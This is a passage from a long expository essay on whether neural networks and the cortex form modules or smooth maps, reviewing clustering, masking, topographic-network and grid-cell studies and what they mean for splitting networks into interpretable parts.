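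Filan and colleagues tested whether the n-cut responds to real separation by placing two handwritten digits side by side. In one task, both digits were the same. In the other, the digits were chosen separately and the network had to add them, so it could process each half on its own. After pruning, the n-cut was 0.72 below the shuffled average for the addition task and 0.11 below it for the same-digit task. With pictures of clothing, the gap between the tasks almost disappeared, at 0.41 and 0.35.

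These results show that training arranges the weights, but the clusters do not pass the boundary test. Comparing a layer with its shuffled versions does not distinguish modules from gradual structure. A layer whose units connect mainly to units with similar orientations would also score better than its shuffled versions. The score also depends on how the weights of ReLU units are scaled, and that scaling can change without affecting the output.

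*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such clusters do separate jobs. The researchers formed clusters from either the weights or the correlations between activations. They then removed the part of each cluster that lay in a single layer and compared the damage with the damage from removing 19 random groups of the same size. More clusters than expected were unusually important. The typical cluster mattered more than a random group in VGG-16, but slightly less in ResNet-18.

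Removing a cluster spread the damage across image classes at least as evenly as removing a random group did. The units in a cluster did tend to respond strongly to a common visual pattern, so they share some content, but it doesn't match the classes. Clusters based on weights and clusters based on activations scored about equally well. This isn't agreement in the sense of the four tests, because two methods can get similar scores while drawing different borders.

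### Two copies of an adder

Clustering units may miss modules, because two functions can use the same unit through different weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules among individual weights instead. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask that keeps or removes each weight. The mask keeps as few weights as possible while the network still performs one chosen function.

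In one experiment, a network had to add the numbers *a* and *b*, and also *c* and *d*, with separate input and output units for each pair. The masks for the two sums shared few weights, although the network could have learned addition once and used it for both. In an LSTM, a type of network that processes its input over several steps, removing the weights for the first sum reduced accuracy on that sum to 2 per cent and left accuracy on the second at 100 per cent. Removing the weights for the second sum left accuracy on the first at 99 per cent and reduced accuracy on the second to 2 per cent.

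This is one of the closest matches to a repeated module in an ordinary trained network. Two separate sets of weights perform the same operation on different inputs, which I infer is similar to how neighbouring hypercolumns serve different parts of the visual field. But Csordás and colleagues didn't report whether the two sets have the same internal arrangement, and the task was already divided into two pairs, each with its own inputs and outputs. When addition and multiplication used the same inputs and outputs, the network still partly separated them in its middle layers but shared more weights near the input and output.

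The researchers also found weights in image networks that served a single class. After they removed the weights used only for aeroplanes, the network tended to mistake aeroplanes for birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background. The masks pass the test of selective damage, most clearly for the two sums. Mask training was stable, but no second method confirmed the borders, and the mask method can only separate functions that the researcher already chose.

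### Groups of units in language models

Developers don't normally train language models to form modules, although some methods, such as *EMO* (2026), encourage it. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested whether modules form anyway. They gave six models 46 tasks in four areas that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they estimated the effect of every unit inside the transformer blocks and selected the most important 0.1 per cent.

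Two tasks in the same area shared 12.9 per cent of these units on average, while tasks in different areas shared 3.0 per cent. Disabling the units for one task lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same area and by 2.5 points on tasks in other areas. The damage was most selective for language, where accuracy fell by 20.4 points within the area and by less than 0.5 outside it. It was much less selective for social reasoning, where the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 points. A clustering program that grouped the tasks by shared units largely recovered the four areas, with an agreement score of 0.78.

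The agreement is strong, since the pattern held in all six models, with different cut-offs for importance and different ways of disabling units. It was largely absent from GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks and separated only language from the rest. The evidence for a boundary is weaker, because Han and colleagues chose tasks from four areas that were already distinct. A continuous family of orientation detectors would also seem to form four separate groups if tested only with lines near four angles. Tasks that mix physical and social reasoning in varying proportions would show whether the overlap changes suddenly or gradually. Two tasks in the same area share only about an eighth of their most important units, so each area is far from a single fixed set of units.

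*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) divided parts of Llama and Vicuna models into communities and found extensive links between those communities.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of units without choosing their functions in advance. For ten million pieces of text, they estimated which five units in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B most influenced the next token. They linked units that were influential together unusually often, then grouped them with a clustering program at six settings, from coarse to fine. On new text, they tested whether removing a group changed the prediction, and whether keeping the group preserved the prediction when they removed almost all the other units in the same layers.

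One group of six units makes the model favour words that begin with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured changes in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of predictions are identical. On 8,000 passages ending in "an", removing the six units gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four units that matter for many kinds of text, out of 86,016 in the six layers, gave 0.053. This is strong evidence that a small set of units can do one job almost by itself.

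The group's exact membership is less clear. Removing any one of the six made almost no difference. In a test on 100 passages, keeping only two gave an average of 0.07, compared with 0.06 for all six. Several smaller sets would therefore pass the same test. Other groups are less flexible, and one that copies names from earlier in the text fails if it loses a single unit.

For 10.3 per cent of new passages, at least one group could account for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3 per cent for randomly shuffled groups. No single setting of the clustering program reached more than 5.7 per cent, and Shilov and colleagues report that the groups also depend on the choice of text. At each setting, the program puts every unit in only one group, even if the unit serves several functions. The best groups have a clear functional boundary, but the division of the model as a whole fails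 the test of agreement.

### Boundaries that no unit shows

A network could have separate parts even if every unit contributes to all of them, because the parts could be different sets of directions in activation space. Saha and colleagues tested this by searching for two subspaces, one for each of two functions. They compared searches that could reorder the units, rotate that space, or apply a more general linear transformation.

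Recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, were trained on 11 simple tasks, including responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and picking the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with the softplus activation function, groups of single units already showed a clear double dissociation, with a score of 0.59. In networks with the S-shaped function tanh, the score for single units was 0, but it rose to 0.37 after a rotation and to 0.47 after a general linear transformation.

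A negative result for units therefore doesn't rule out modules. But the search was designed to separate two unrelated tasks, and separating them doesn't show where a border between related tasks would lie. Saha and colleagues also reported separate subspaces for content and style in image models, and for grammar and meaning in language models. They tested these by checking which images or sentences lay close together in each subspace, which is weaker evidence than selective damage. The agreement test also has a split result, because in the tanh networks the border appears only in the transformed space.

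### Borders built into the network

Some networks have borders because their designers put them there. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) studied image networks whose layers split into branches that can't exchange information until they rejoin. The designers of AlexNet, an influential 2012 network, split its first layers into two branches so they could train it on two processors. One branch developed black-and-white line detectors and the other mostly colour detectors. The same division appeared when researchers retrained AlexNet, used other network designs or switched to another set of photographs.

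InceptionV1 has four branches in most of its layers. In mixed3b, the layer with the ten curve detectors, all 30 curve-related units are in one branch, which contains 96 of the layer's 480 units. If units were assigned to branches at random, the chance of this would be less than one in 10<sup>20</sup>. That branch uses larger filters than the others, which may suit curves, but Voss and colleagues doubt that filter size is the whole explanation, because the matching branch in the previous layer specialises in colour. The boundary between branches is less strict for SAE latents than for units, since Gorton found many features spread over several branches.

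Voss and colleagues then asked whether the branches only reveal a division that would exist without them. They took networks without branches in the first two layers and looked for the main differences in what units connect to. The largest difference was between colour and black-and-white, and the second seemed to be between fine and coarse patterns. They cautiously compare such specialisation to area V2 of the visual cortex, where one type of stripe is sensitive to orientation or brightness and another to colour.

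The same two properties organise networks with and without branches, which is good evidence that the two kinds of network agree. But in the networks without branches, the units are arranged along axes, and an axis from colour to black-and-white can exist with or without a gap in the middle. When Voss and colleagues split the first layer of a small network into four branches, they got four groups: fine black-and-white patterns, medium and mostly black-and-white ones, medium coloured ones, and coarse coloured ones. The number of groups followed the number of branches, just as the number of arcs on a ring depends on the number of cuts.

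## What makes a network form smooth maps or separate modules?

In Voss and colleagues' small network, the number of groups followed the number of branches, so a designer can create modules by dividing a layer into parts. A designer can also give a layer a continuous layout, as in a topographic network, where each unit has a position on an artificial sheet and training encourages nearby units to behave alike. Researchers can use these networks to test whether ordinary networks lack pinwheels only because they lack a sheet.

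### Self-organising maps

Theorists put artificial units on a sheet long before anyone could train deep networks. Obermayer and colleagues compared their macaque maps with a self-organising map, an algorithm devised by Teuvo Kohonen. Each unit *r* on a flat grid has a list of preferences *w*(*r*), with two numbers for position in the visual field, two for orientation and one for eye preference. At each step, the algorithm draws a random stimulus *v* made of the same five numbers, finds the unit *s* whose preferences are closest to it, and updates the units:

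$$w(r) \leftarrow w(r) + \varepsilon\, h(r,s)\,[\,v - w(r)\,].$$

Here ε is a small step size, and *h* is largest for the winning unit and shrinks with distance from it on the grid. The winner's neighbours therefore move towards the stimulus even if they matched it poorly. The elastic net instead updates each unit according to its own match and smooths the map separately.

On a sheet of 512 by 512 units, the algorithm produced pinwheels, linear zones and eye stripes. The pinwheels tended to lie along the middle of the stripes, and the orientation bands crossed the stripes at steep angles. Obermayer and colleagues explain that both tendencies arise because neighbouring units have to stay about equally far apart in the five-dimensional space. Orientation therefore has to change slowly where eye preference changes quickly, and quickly where eye preference changes slowly.

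The researchers chose those five properties themselves, and the units never had to recognise anything. Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, instead used properties that a network had learned. They described each photograph by its 4,096 activations in the layer before the output of a trained AlexNet, then used a self-organising map to spread that activation space over a sheet. Some regions of the sheet came to respond more strongly to faces, and others to scenes.

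AlexNet had no such layout when it learned these features. So a face region can appear when someone flattens a space of features onto a sheet, even if the network has no separate face module. Doshi and Konkle suggest that the same may be true of the brain's object areas, although their map lacked some of the patterns found in the cortex.

### Training a network on a sheet

Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, made the layout part of training. They gave each convolutional layer of an image network its own sheet and trained the network on photographs without labels. To the usual training objective they added a spatial term, which is smaller when nearby units respond more alike than distant ones. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, use a term of the same kind for a language model and write it as

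$$SL = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(1 - \mathrm{corr}(\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{d})\bigr).$$

For each pair of units, the list **r** contains the correlation between their responses, and the list **d** contains one divided by the distance between them. Suppose three units lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 3. If the pairs at distances 1, 2 and 3 have response correlations of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the term is almost zero. Reversing the order of the correlations raises it to 0.93. A weight α sets how much the term counts relative to the task.

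Margalit and colleagues compared an early layer of their network with the macaque's primary visual cortex. Their smoothness score measures how much more similar the preferred orientations of nearby units are than those of distant ones, and they counted pinwheels in an area of one column spacing squared:

| | Smoothness | Pinwheels | Sharply tuned units |
|---|---|---|---|
| With spatial term | 0.64–0.83 | 2.0–2.3 | 20–31% |
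| Without spatial term | 0.28–0.39 | 0.2–0.8 | 35–50% |
| Untrained | 0.03–0.04 | 0 | 1–3% |
| Self-organising map | 0.92 | 3.7–4.5 | 0% |
| Macaque | 0.68 | about 3.1 | 45% |

The self-organising map here uses hand-picked properties. A map clearly forms only with the spatial term, though the term also reduces the share of sharply tuned units. The pinwheels are more surprising than the smoothness, because the term rewards smoothness directly and a smooth map could consist of plain stripes.

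Even so, the pinwheel count is weak evidence of a brain-like process. A random smooth map with a single spacing has about 3.14 pinwheels in the same area, and the network has fewer. The macaque figure is uncertain. Obermayer and colleagues found 5.5 pinwheels per square millimetre and a spacing of 710 micrometres, which gives about 2.8.

A later layer developed patches of units that preferred faces, bodies, written characters, places or objects. The number and size of the patches were close to those in eight people's brain scans. But the network also had patches for objects, which the people lacked, and a large place patch with face patches on both sides. Margalit and colleagues chose α by comparing the results with brain data, so part of the agreement comes from fitting rather than prediction. At very high values of α, the maps deteriorated.

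The category patches depended on what the network learned, but the pinwheels mostly did not. A version trained to name objects had about as many pinwheels (2.07) but no category patches at the same α. Training on noise or simple artificial patterns produced maps like those in the primary visual cortex, but not the later organisation.

This network still used weight sharing, which ties together units in distant parts of the sheet. The researchers therefore had to rearrange the units before training so that a smooth map was possible. Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, removed weight sharing, so every unit learned its own weights. Their objective for each network was

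$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{\text{layers}} \left\langle \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\,\delta(w_{i,j}, w_{i+1,j}) + \delta(w_{i,j}, w_{i,j+1})\,\bigr]\right\rangle.$$

Here δ is one minus the cosine between two units' weights, and the angle brackets stand for an average over the units of a layer. The term compares each unit with its neighbours below and to the right. Unlike the term used by Margalit and colleagues, it rewards similar weights and not just similar responses, which two units can have merely because their features tend to occur in the same pictures.

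Lu and colleagues trained three kinds of network with the same number of units on the same photographs. The networks with the spatial term developed smooth orientation maps with pinwheels in the first layer, and clusters for faces, tools and places in the last. Networks with neither the spatial term nor weight sharing developed the scattered "salt and pepper" layout known from rodents. Convolutional networks, laid out on the same sheet, showed an exactly repeating pattern. So the task and the photographs did not determine the arrangement.

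The convolutional networks were also the most accurate, at 43.2 per cent, compared with 36.9 per cent without weight sharing and 34.5 to 36.0 per cent with the spatial term. Exact repetition helped the networks recognise objects, probably because each filter could learn from every part of the image.

The smooth maps were uneven, with a greater variety of orientation detectors in the centre than at the edges, so studying only a patch near the edge would give a poor idea of the centre. When Lu and colleagues shifted the training photographs 30 pixels down and to the right, the varied region shifted too. In the networks with α = 10, disabling a quarter of the units in varied regions reduced accuracy from 36 to 10 per cent, while disabling a quarter in uniform regions reduced it to 29 per cent.

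The design does contain a repeating block, a small square of neighbouring units that all receive input from the same part of the layer below. Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023) called these squares "hypercolumns" in an earlier version of the work. But the squares are built into the wiring, and the spatial term applies across their edges as well as inside them, so the learned orientation map can continue smoothly from one square to the next.

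### Do the patches have borders?

The outline that makes a patch on a map look like a module may come from the analysis. Margalit and colleagues found patches by keeping the units whose preference exceeded a threshold, and Rathi and colleagues did much the same for language.

*TopoLM* uses a version of the GPT-2 small architecture with the 784 units in each layer arranged on a 28 by 28 grid. The researchers assigned the units' positions at random in each layer, because otherwise the model could satisfy the spatial term by passing the same pattern from layer to layer. They measured the clustering of responses to nouns and verbs with Moran's *I*, which is close to 1 if neighbouring units have similar preferences and close to 0 if preferences are scattered. The model scored 0.48 and an ordinary version scored 0.11.

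After the activations were blurred to imitate a brain scan, the scores were 0.81 and 0.60, compared with 0.96 for the human data. Much of the apparent clustering in the ordinary model therefore came from the blur, as with the false pinwheels in optical images.

Moran's *I* can't distinguish a patch from a gradient. If preference changed evenly from nouns on one side of a 28-by-28 sheet to verbs on the other, with no border, the score would still be about 0.94.

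A smoothness term also makes borders less likely. Suppose the weights must turn 90 degrees between a face patch and a place patch in one of Lu and colleagues' networks. A single 90-degree step adds 1 to the sum of the cosine distances, but ten steps of 9 degrees add only about 0.12. A lack of borders in such a network would therefore be weak evidence that the features have none. A sharp border that formed despite the smoothness term would be much more informative.

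Another way to create a layout is to restrict which units can connect. *Topoformer* (2025) does this in a transformer, and it too develops organised maps without a large loss in performance. However, its neighbouring units can be similar without being specialised. When Rathi and colleagues tested it on nouns and verbs, it had a high clustering score of 0.66, but only about 11 per cent of its units showed a significant difference between the two.

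The largest recent model, Topo-Omni, puts everything on one sheet. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an existing model for images, sound and text, and trained it further with a spatial term. Topo-Omni developed clusters for faces, scenes, voices and language, among others, and smooth maps of position in the visual field, but they report that "no clear pinwheels emerge".

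They then suppressed the 10 per cent of units in the image part that were most selective for faces. The model lost almost all its ability to identify faces but mostly kept its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects. This is good evidence of specialised units, but the researchers chose those units by their responses, not by whether they lay inside a border on the sheet. They also point out that similar experiments work in models without a spatial layout.

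Some of the borders in Topo-Omni come from the original model, which had separate components for images, sound and language. The image and sound parts lie side by side on the sheet, with the language part above them. For the visual tests, the researchers looked for clusters only inside the image part. Without that restriction, units selective for the same categories also appeared in the language part.

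The layout did not measurably reduce Topo-Omni's performance. The model scored 43.8 per cent on a test that combines images, sound and text, against 43.7 for a version trained further without the spatial term. Results for earlier models were mixed. *TopoLM* scored five points lower on a grammar test but three points higher on a set of other language tasks, while the object-recognition accuracy of Margalit and colleagues' network fell from 48.5 to 43.9 per cent. Topo-Omni had the advantage of starting from a fully trained model, whose outputs it learned to reproduce.

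Al-Tahan, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Topographic Auditory Models Replicate Signatures of Human Auditory Cortex*, extended the approach to hearing. But the approach does not reproduce every map. Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, found a gradient in human visual cortex that follows how closely objects and body parts are linked to action. Cortinovis reports in a doctoral thesis that topographic networks consistently fail to account for this gradient. Smoothness can arrange only what a network has learned, and a network trained without handling objects may not learn what they are used for.

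### Wiring and energy

A spatial term is a convenient proxy for fibre length, because the fibres between similar cells can be short if those cells are neighbours. Margalit and colleagues estimated the length needed by adding imaginary fibres between successive layers until every strongly active unit was close to the end of one. The total length fell as α rose, although training had never penalised it directly. Recognition also became worse, so moderate values of α gave the best balance between short fibres and accurate recognition.

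Lu and colleagues estimated energy use from the size of the units' inputs and outputs. Compared with the networks without the spatial term, the smooth networks with α = 100 used a little over a third as much energy, and the convolutional networks used about ten times as much.

These savings make it plausible that evolution favoured maps, but they don't show that saving wiring or energy causes maps to form. In both studies, the researchers rewarded smoothness and measured the savings afterwards. To test this, they would have to penalise wiring length alone and see whether a map appears. Margalit and colleagues explain that weight sharing made such a test difficult in their network.

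### Modules by design

In some brain-inspired networks, the hypercolumn is a premise. *Brain-like combination of feedforward and recurrent network components achieves prototype extraction* (2022) describes one whose hidden layer contains 100 hypercolumns of 100 minicolumns each. A minicolumn stands for a group of cells with similar responses, and within each hypercolumn the minicolumns compete:

$$\pi_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

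The input to minicolumn *j* is *s*<sub>j</sub>, its activity is π<sub>j</sub>, and the sum covers only the minicolumns in the same hypercolumn. Activity in each hypercolumn therefore adds up to 1. If one minicolumn becomes more active, the others in its hypercolumn become less active, but minicolumns in other hypercolumns are not directly affected. The equation thus creates a perfect boundary around each hypercolumn before the network has seen any data.

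Learning changes the connections according to how often minicolumns are active together:

$$w_{ij} = \log\frac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,p_j}.$$

If two minicolumns are each active 10 per cent of the time, independently of each other, they are active together 1 per cent of the time and the weight between them is zero. If they are active together 5 per cent of the time, the weight is log 5, or about 1.6. This is a Hebbian rule, meaning that it strengthens connections between units that are active together.

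The rule determines what each minicolumn responds to, but it can't change the number of hypercolumns or move a minicolumn from one to another. The input is organized the same way, with each of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit treated as a hypercolumn of two minicolumns.

Large language models often have a different built-in partition. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The experts have separate weights, so their boundaries are as definite as those of the built-in hypercolumns, but each expert may not do a distinct job. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that building modules into simple networks does not in general guarantee that the modules specialise in different functions.

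### How a gradient can become discrete

The brain has modules that seem to form without a built-in partition. Grid cells, in a region called the entorhinal cortex, help an animal keep track of where it is. Each cell fires at many places on the floor, which form a regular triangular grid. The spacing of the grid increases in steps from the top of the region to the bottom.

*Microcircuits for spatial coding in the medial entorhinal cortex* reviews recordings from large numbers of grid cells. The spacing and orientation of their grids fall into a few fairly narrow ranges, which define at least four modules. The modules occupy overlapping bands of tissue, so researchers can separate them more clearly by the cells' grids than by their positions. This is encouraging for work on artificial networks, where features have no positions.

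Mikail Khona, Sarthak Chandra and Ila Fiete showed in *Nature* in 2025 how sharply separated modules can form, by a process they call peak selection. Their theory combines two older ideas, according to the MIT News article *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems*. One is that cells sense their position from a smooth gradient, such as a gradual change in the concentration of a chemical. The other, from Alan Turing, is that competition between neighbours creates repeating patterns.

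A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can work. Let *k* be the number of grid periods in a fixed length of floor, so a larger *k* means a finer grid. Suppose that a pattern with a given *k* grows at the rate

$$g(k) = \cos(2\pi k) - (k - c)^2,$$

and that the fastest-growing pattern wins. The second part favours values of *k* near *c*, a property of the cells that changes smoothly along the cortex. The first part is the same everywhere and has peaks at whole numbers, because some patterns fit the interactions between cells better than others.

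Without the first part, the winning *k* would equal *c* and change just as smoothly. With it, the winning *k* rises only from 1.00 to about 1.02 as *c* rises from 1 to just under 1.5. It then jumps to 1.98, and jumps again to about 2.98 at *c* = 2.5. A steady change in *c* from 1 to 3 therefore produces three modules, although no property of the cells changes abruptly. Stretching the same gradient over a longer piece of cortex would make the modules wider without adding any.

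The full theory predicts that the number of modules stays the same as the system grows and that their spacings follow simple ratios. Khona notes that there may be no gene or cell property that changes abruptly where the grid spacing does.

Other models also need interactions to produce the steps. In *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules*, 12 networks are arranged in a row, and cells inhibit one another over a longer distance in each successive network. When the networks are not connected, the grid spacing increases in proportion to that distance, without steps. Urdapilleta, Si and Treves (2017) described earlier, in *Selforganization of modular activity of grid cells*, units that would vary continuously on their own but formed discrete modules when they interacted.

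These are theories of how the modules could form, and researchers did not observe modules forming in any experiment described here. Real modules are also less uniform than the name suggests. Redman, Acosta-Mendoza and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust variability of grid cell properties within individual grid modules* that grid properties vary within a single module.

Grid modules may still be closer to the ice-cube drawing than anything in the visual cortex. Cells in the same module have grids with nearly the same spacing but shifted to different positions. If each module includes every shift, it is a complete, bounded set that is repeated in other modules with different spacing. This comparison with hypercolumns is an inference. I also infer that competing features in artificial networks could form modules even when the underlying conditions change smoothly.

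### When units specialise

The causes described so far involve a layout or a partition. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) developed a theory that requires neither in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*. They asked when each unit will represent a single variable rather than a mix of several. They call a representation modular if no unit depends on more than one variable.

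The basic model is a linear network that has to encode some variables and recover them exactly. Its units can't have negative activity, just as nerve cells can't fire at a negative rate. The best solution has the lowest energy, defined as the average squared activity plus a penalty on the weights. A unit that represents a variable with negative values needs a constant added to its activity to keep it from falling below zero, and a larger constant raises the energy.

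Take two variables, *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>, whose values lie between −1 and 1. A modular pair of units would be

$$z_1 = s_1 + 1, \qquad z_2 = s_2 + 1.$$

A mixed pair that carries the same information, with weights of the same total size, would be

$$z_1 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}} + b, \qquad z_2 = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}} + b.$$

The constant *b* has to be just large enough to keep both units at or above zero. If the data contain all four corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), both variables can be at their lowest together, so *b* has to be 1.41. If the data contain only the corners of a diamond, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), one variable is always zero when the other is at its lowest, and *b* can be 0.71. With each point equally common, the average squared activities of the two units add up to:

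| Data | Modular pair | Mixed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 | 6 |
| Diamond | 3 | 2 |

The modular pair is more efficient for the square, and the mixed pair is more efficient for the diamond. In both shapes the variables are uncorrelated and range from −1 to 1, but they can take extreme values together only in the square.

Dorrell and colleagues proved an exact condition. After subtracting each variable's average, let *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> be the distances from zero to the variables' lowest values, and let *q* be the average of their product. (If a variable reaches further below zero than above it, its sign has to be reversed.) These numbers define an ellipse, made up of the points *y* for which

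$$y^\top F^{-1} y = 1, \qquad F = \begin{pmatrix} m_1^2 & -q \\ -q & m_2^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best representation is modular if and only if this ellipse fits inside the shape a rubber band would form if stretched around the data points. In the example, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square but not inside the diamond.

The best representation is therefore modular if all four corners of the square occur, even if two of them are rare and the variables are strongly correlated. The variables don't have to be statistically independent, because even a rare combination forces a mixed unit to have a large constant. In one test, removing a single data point changed the best representation from modular to mixed.

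The researchers also tested nonlinear networks, to which the theorem does not apply. In one task, each image had one lit pixel, and the network had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it held there. With nonnegative activity and an energy penalty, separate units represented region and position. Removing combinations from the corners of the nine-by-nine table of regions and positions made the units increasingly mixed, but removing the diagonal did not. Without these constraints, the units did not separate region from position even when all combinations occurred.

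This kind of module separates variables from one another but doesn't divide a single variable into parts. The theory could explain why different units represent colour and orientation, but it wouldn't predict a repeating set of orientations. By its definition, a cortical cell that prefers vertical lines and responds mainly to the left eye is mixed, and the compartments of the ice-cube drawing are full of such cells.

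Whether modules form depends on the task as well as the range of the data. In *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi (2026) studied networks that performed complex tasks, such as those in which the correct response depends on context. Specialised groups of units formed only when the input had few dimensions, and they formed without anatomical constraints. The paper also describes modules that exist only as perpendicular subspaces.

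Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) report in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* that a training penalty also leads to modular connections. The penalty is motivated by Poisson noise, which grows with a cell's firing rate.

### Which causes apply to language models?

The units of an ordinary transformer aren't arranged on a sheet, so layout and wiring length don't affect it. Topographic versions form maps because of a term added to the training loss or because their connections are restricted.

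The range theory is harder to apply. In Dorrell and colleagues' linear model, the penalty on activity determines whether units are modular or mixed, but developers commonly penalise large weights. The theory also requires that activity can't be negative, which is true of units after a ReLU but not of the residual stream.

SAEs fit the theory's assumptions better than the models they are used on. Their latents can't be negative if they use a ReLU, training usually penalises or limits activity, and the decoder is linear. An SAE might therefore separate or mix two variables depending on which combinations occur in its training text, whatever the model's own units do. This is an inference, because the theorem covers linear encoders and an SAE's encoder is nonlinear. Researchers could test it by training two SAEs on the same model and removing extreme combinations of two known variables from one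 SAE's training text.

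## Should the hypercolumn idea guide how researchers split networks into parts?

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: splitting it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. The hypercolumn idea concerns the first step, so a mistake about it would also undermine the later steps. Neuroscientists have already faced this problem with the cortical column, and their experience helps show when a concept is no longer useful.

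### When to retire a concept

Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, treat concepts as tools that suit some purposes and not others. They argue that the central purpose of the cortical column concept was to identify a building block of the mammalian cortex, with anatomical borders and the same computation everywhere. In their view, scientists should retire a concept if it persistently fails at its central purpose, but not after a single failure, because better methods might fix the problem.

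They think the column has failed in this way. Better methods did not reveal the missing borders, even around Mountcastle's narrower columns, and many areas of the cortex lack columnar responses. In the primary auditory cortex, for example, some maps occupy only certain layers. The variation between species also doesn't match what the animals can do. Many rodents have barrels, which are separate patches of cortex that respond to the whiskers, but cats, raccoons and beavers have whiskers without barrels, and guinea pigs have barrels even though they don't sweep their whiskers to feel things.

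Columns can exist without being a building block of the cortex, and researchers can still use them to test new brain-imaging methods or to study how the cortex develops.

To replace a concept, scientists must also believe its purpose is still worth pursuing, and the replacement must avoid the old problems, or it is only a new name. Horton and Adams reject the purpose and want a separate, detailed description of the circuits in each area, while Da Costa and Martin keep it and propose the canonical microcircuit as the building block.

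In this circuit, weak signals from the relay reach layer 4, whose cells excite cells in layers 2 and 3. Those cells exchange signals with layer 5, which sends signals to layer 6 and to regions below the cortex. Excitatory cells amplify the input by exciting one another, while inhibition suppresses the less active cells. The cells taking part therefore change from moment to moment.

Haueis and Margulies explain that the circuit avoids two of the column's problems. It doesn't specify a spatial border, so finding none is not evidence against it, and it allows neighbouring cells to respond differently. Whether all mammals share the circuit is still unknown. Other researchers have used a circuit derived from the cat's visual cortex to model an eye-movement area in primates, but a successful model does not show that the two areas are wired alike.

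Haueis and Margulies do not discuss artificial networks, but by their standard it is too early to retire the hypercolumn idea there. Hardly anyone has tried it, so it cannot have failed persistently. Its purpose, learning about many parts by studying one, is worth pursuing in a model with millions of features. But researchers already know which assumptions caused trouble in the cortex, and they have no reason to start by assuming that modules have a fixed size or a border.

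The closest counterpart in a neural network to the canonical microcircuit is probably what Olah calls a motif, a low-level pattern of connections that recurs. One example is the weights that combine curves into circles at several sizes. The features a motif connects don't have to form a bounded set, so researchers can look for motifs without first dividing the features into sets, and use the four tests to check any set they find.

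### Is there order above the level of features?

The volume of activation space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so nobody can understand it point by point. Features help because researchers can think about them one at a time. If there are also too many features, Olah hopes that they are organised into larger structures that would make them manageable in the same way. Feature families are the simplest such structure he can imagine.

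His hope does not depend on modules. When he discusses the experiments on branched networks, he prefers the result from networks without branches, because it arranges the units along several axes instead of dividing them in two. He expects this kind of order to appear in the weights if related features connect more strongly to each other than to unrelated ones, and he thinks superposition hides the order in language models. He calls the whole essay extremely speculative.

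One objection is that order among features saves less work when exceptions matter. Olah would eventually like to check claims such as "a model will never lie", perhaps by going through a complete set of features. One unusual feature in a family could make such a claim false, so researchers would still have to check them all. A defender could reply that a known rule makes each check quick, because a program can compare each feature's weights with the rule's predictions.

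Sharkey and colleagues are less confident about the existing methods. They argue against dividing a network into units, attention heads or layers, because single units and heads often do several unrelated jobs and some representations seem to span several layers. The branches of InceptionV1, which specialise in colour or curves, show that a designer's divisions sometimes match the network's own, but ordinary transformers have no such branches.

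SAEs ignore these divisions, but they treat features as a "bag" with no arrangement, so a list of latents doesn't explain why some point in similar directions. Sharkey and colleagues think this could be a fundamental problem if a network's behaviour depends on how every feature relates to every other. They also give the best reply, that only the relations between nearby features may matter. Researchers could then keep the list and add a description of each small neighbourhood, such as the order of the days around the weekday circle.

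Two other findings in their review suggest that a list of latents is incomplete. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10 per cent of its computing power. SAEs trained on ordinary text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had them, so the parts a researcher finds depend on the text used to train the SAE.

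In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) questions whether such a list could be enough. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, accepts that networks represent some things as directions. He doubts the stronger claim that everything a network does reduces to directions, each with one meaning that people can understand. If that claim were true, a long enough list of features would explain the whole network.

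One of his counterexamples is a program's loop counter, which has a definite job but doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. A researcher who labels latents by the texts that activate them would probably not recognise it.

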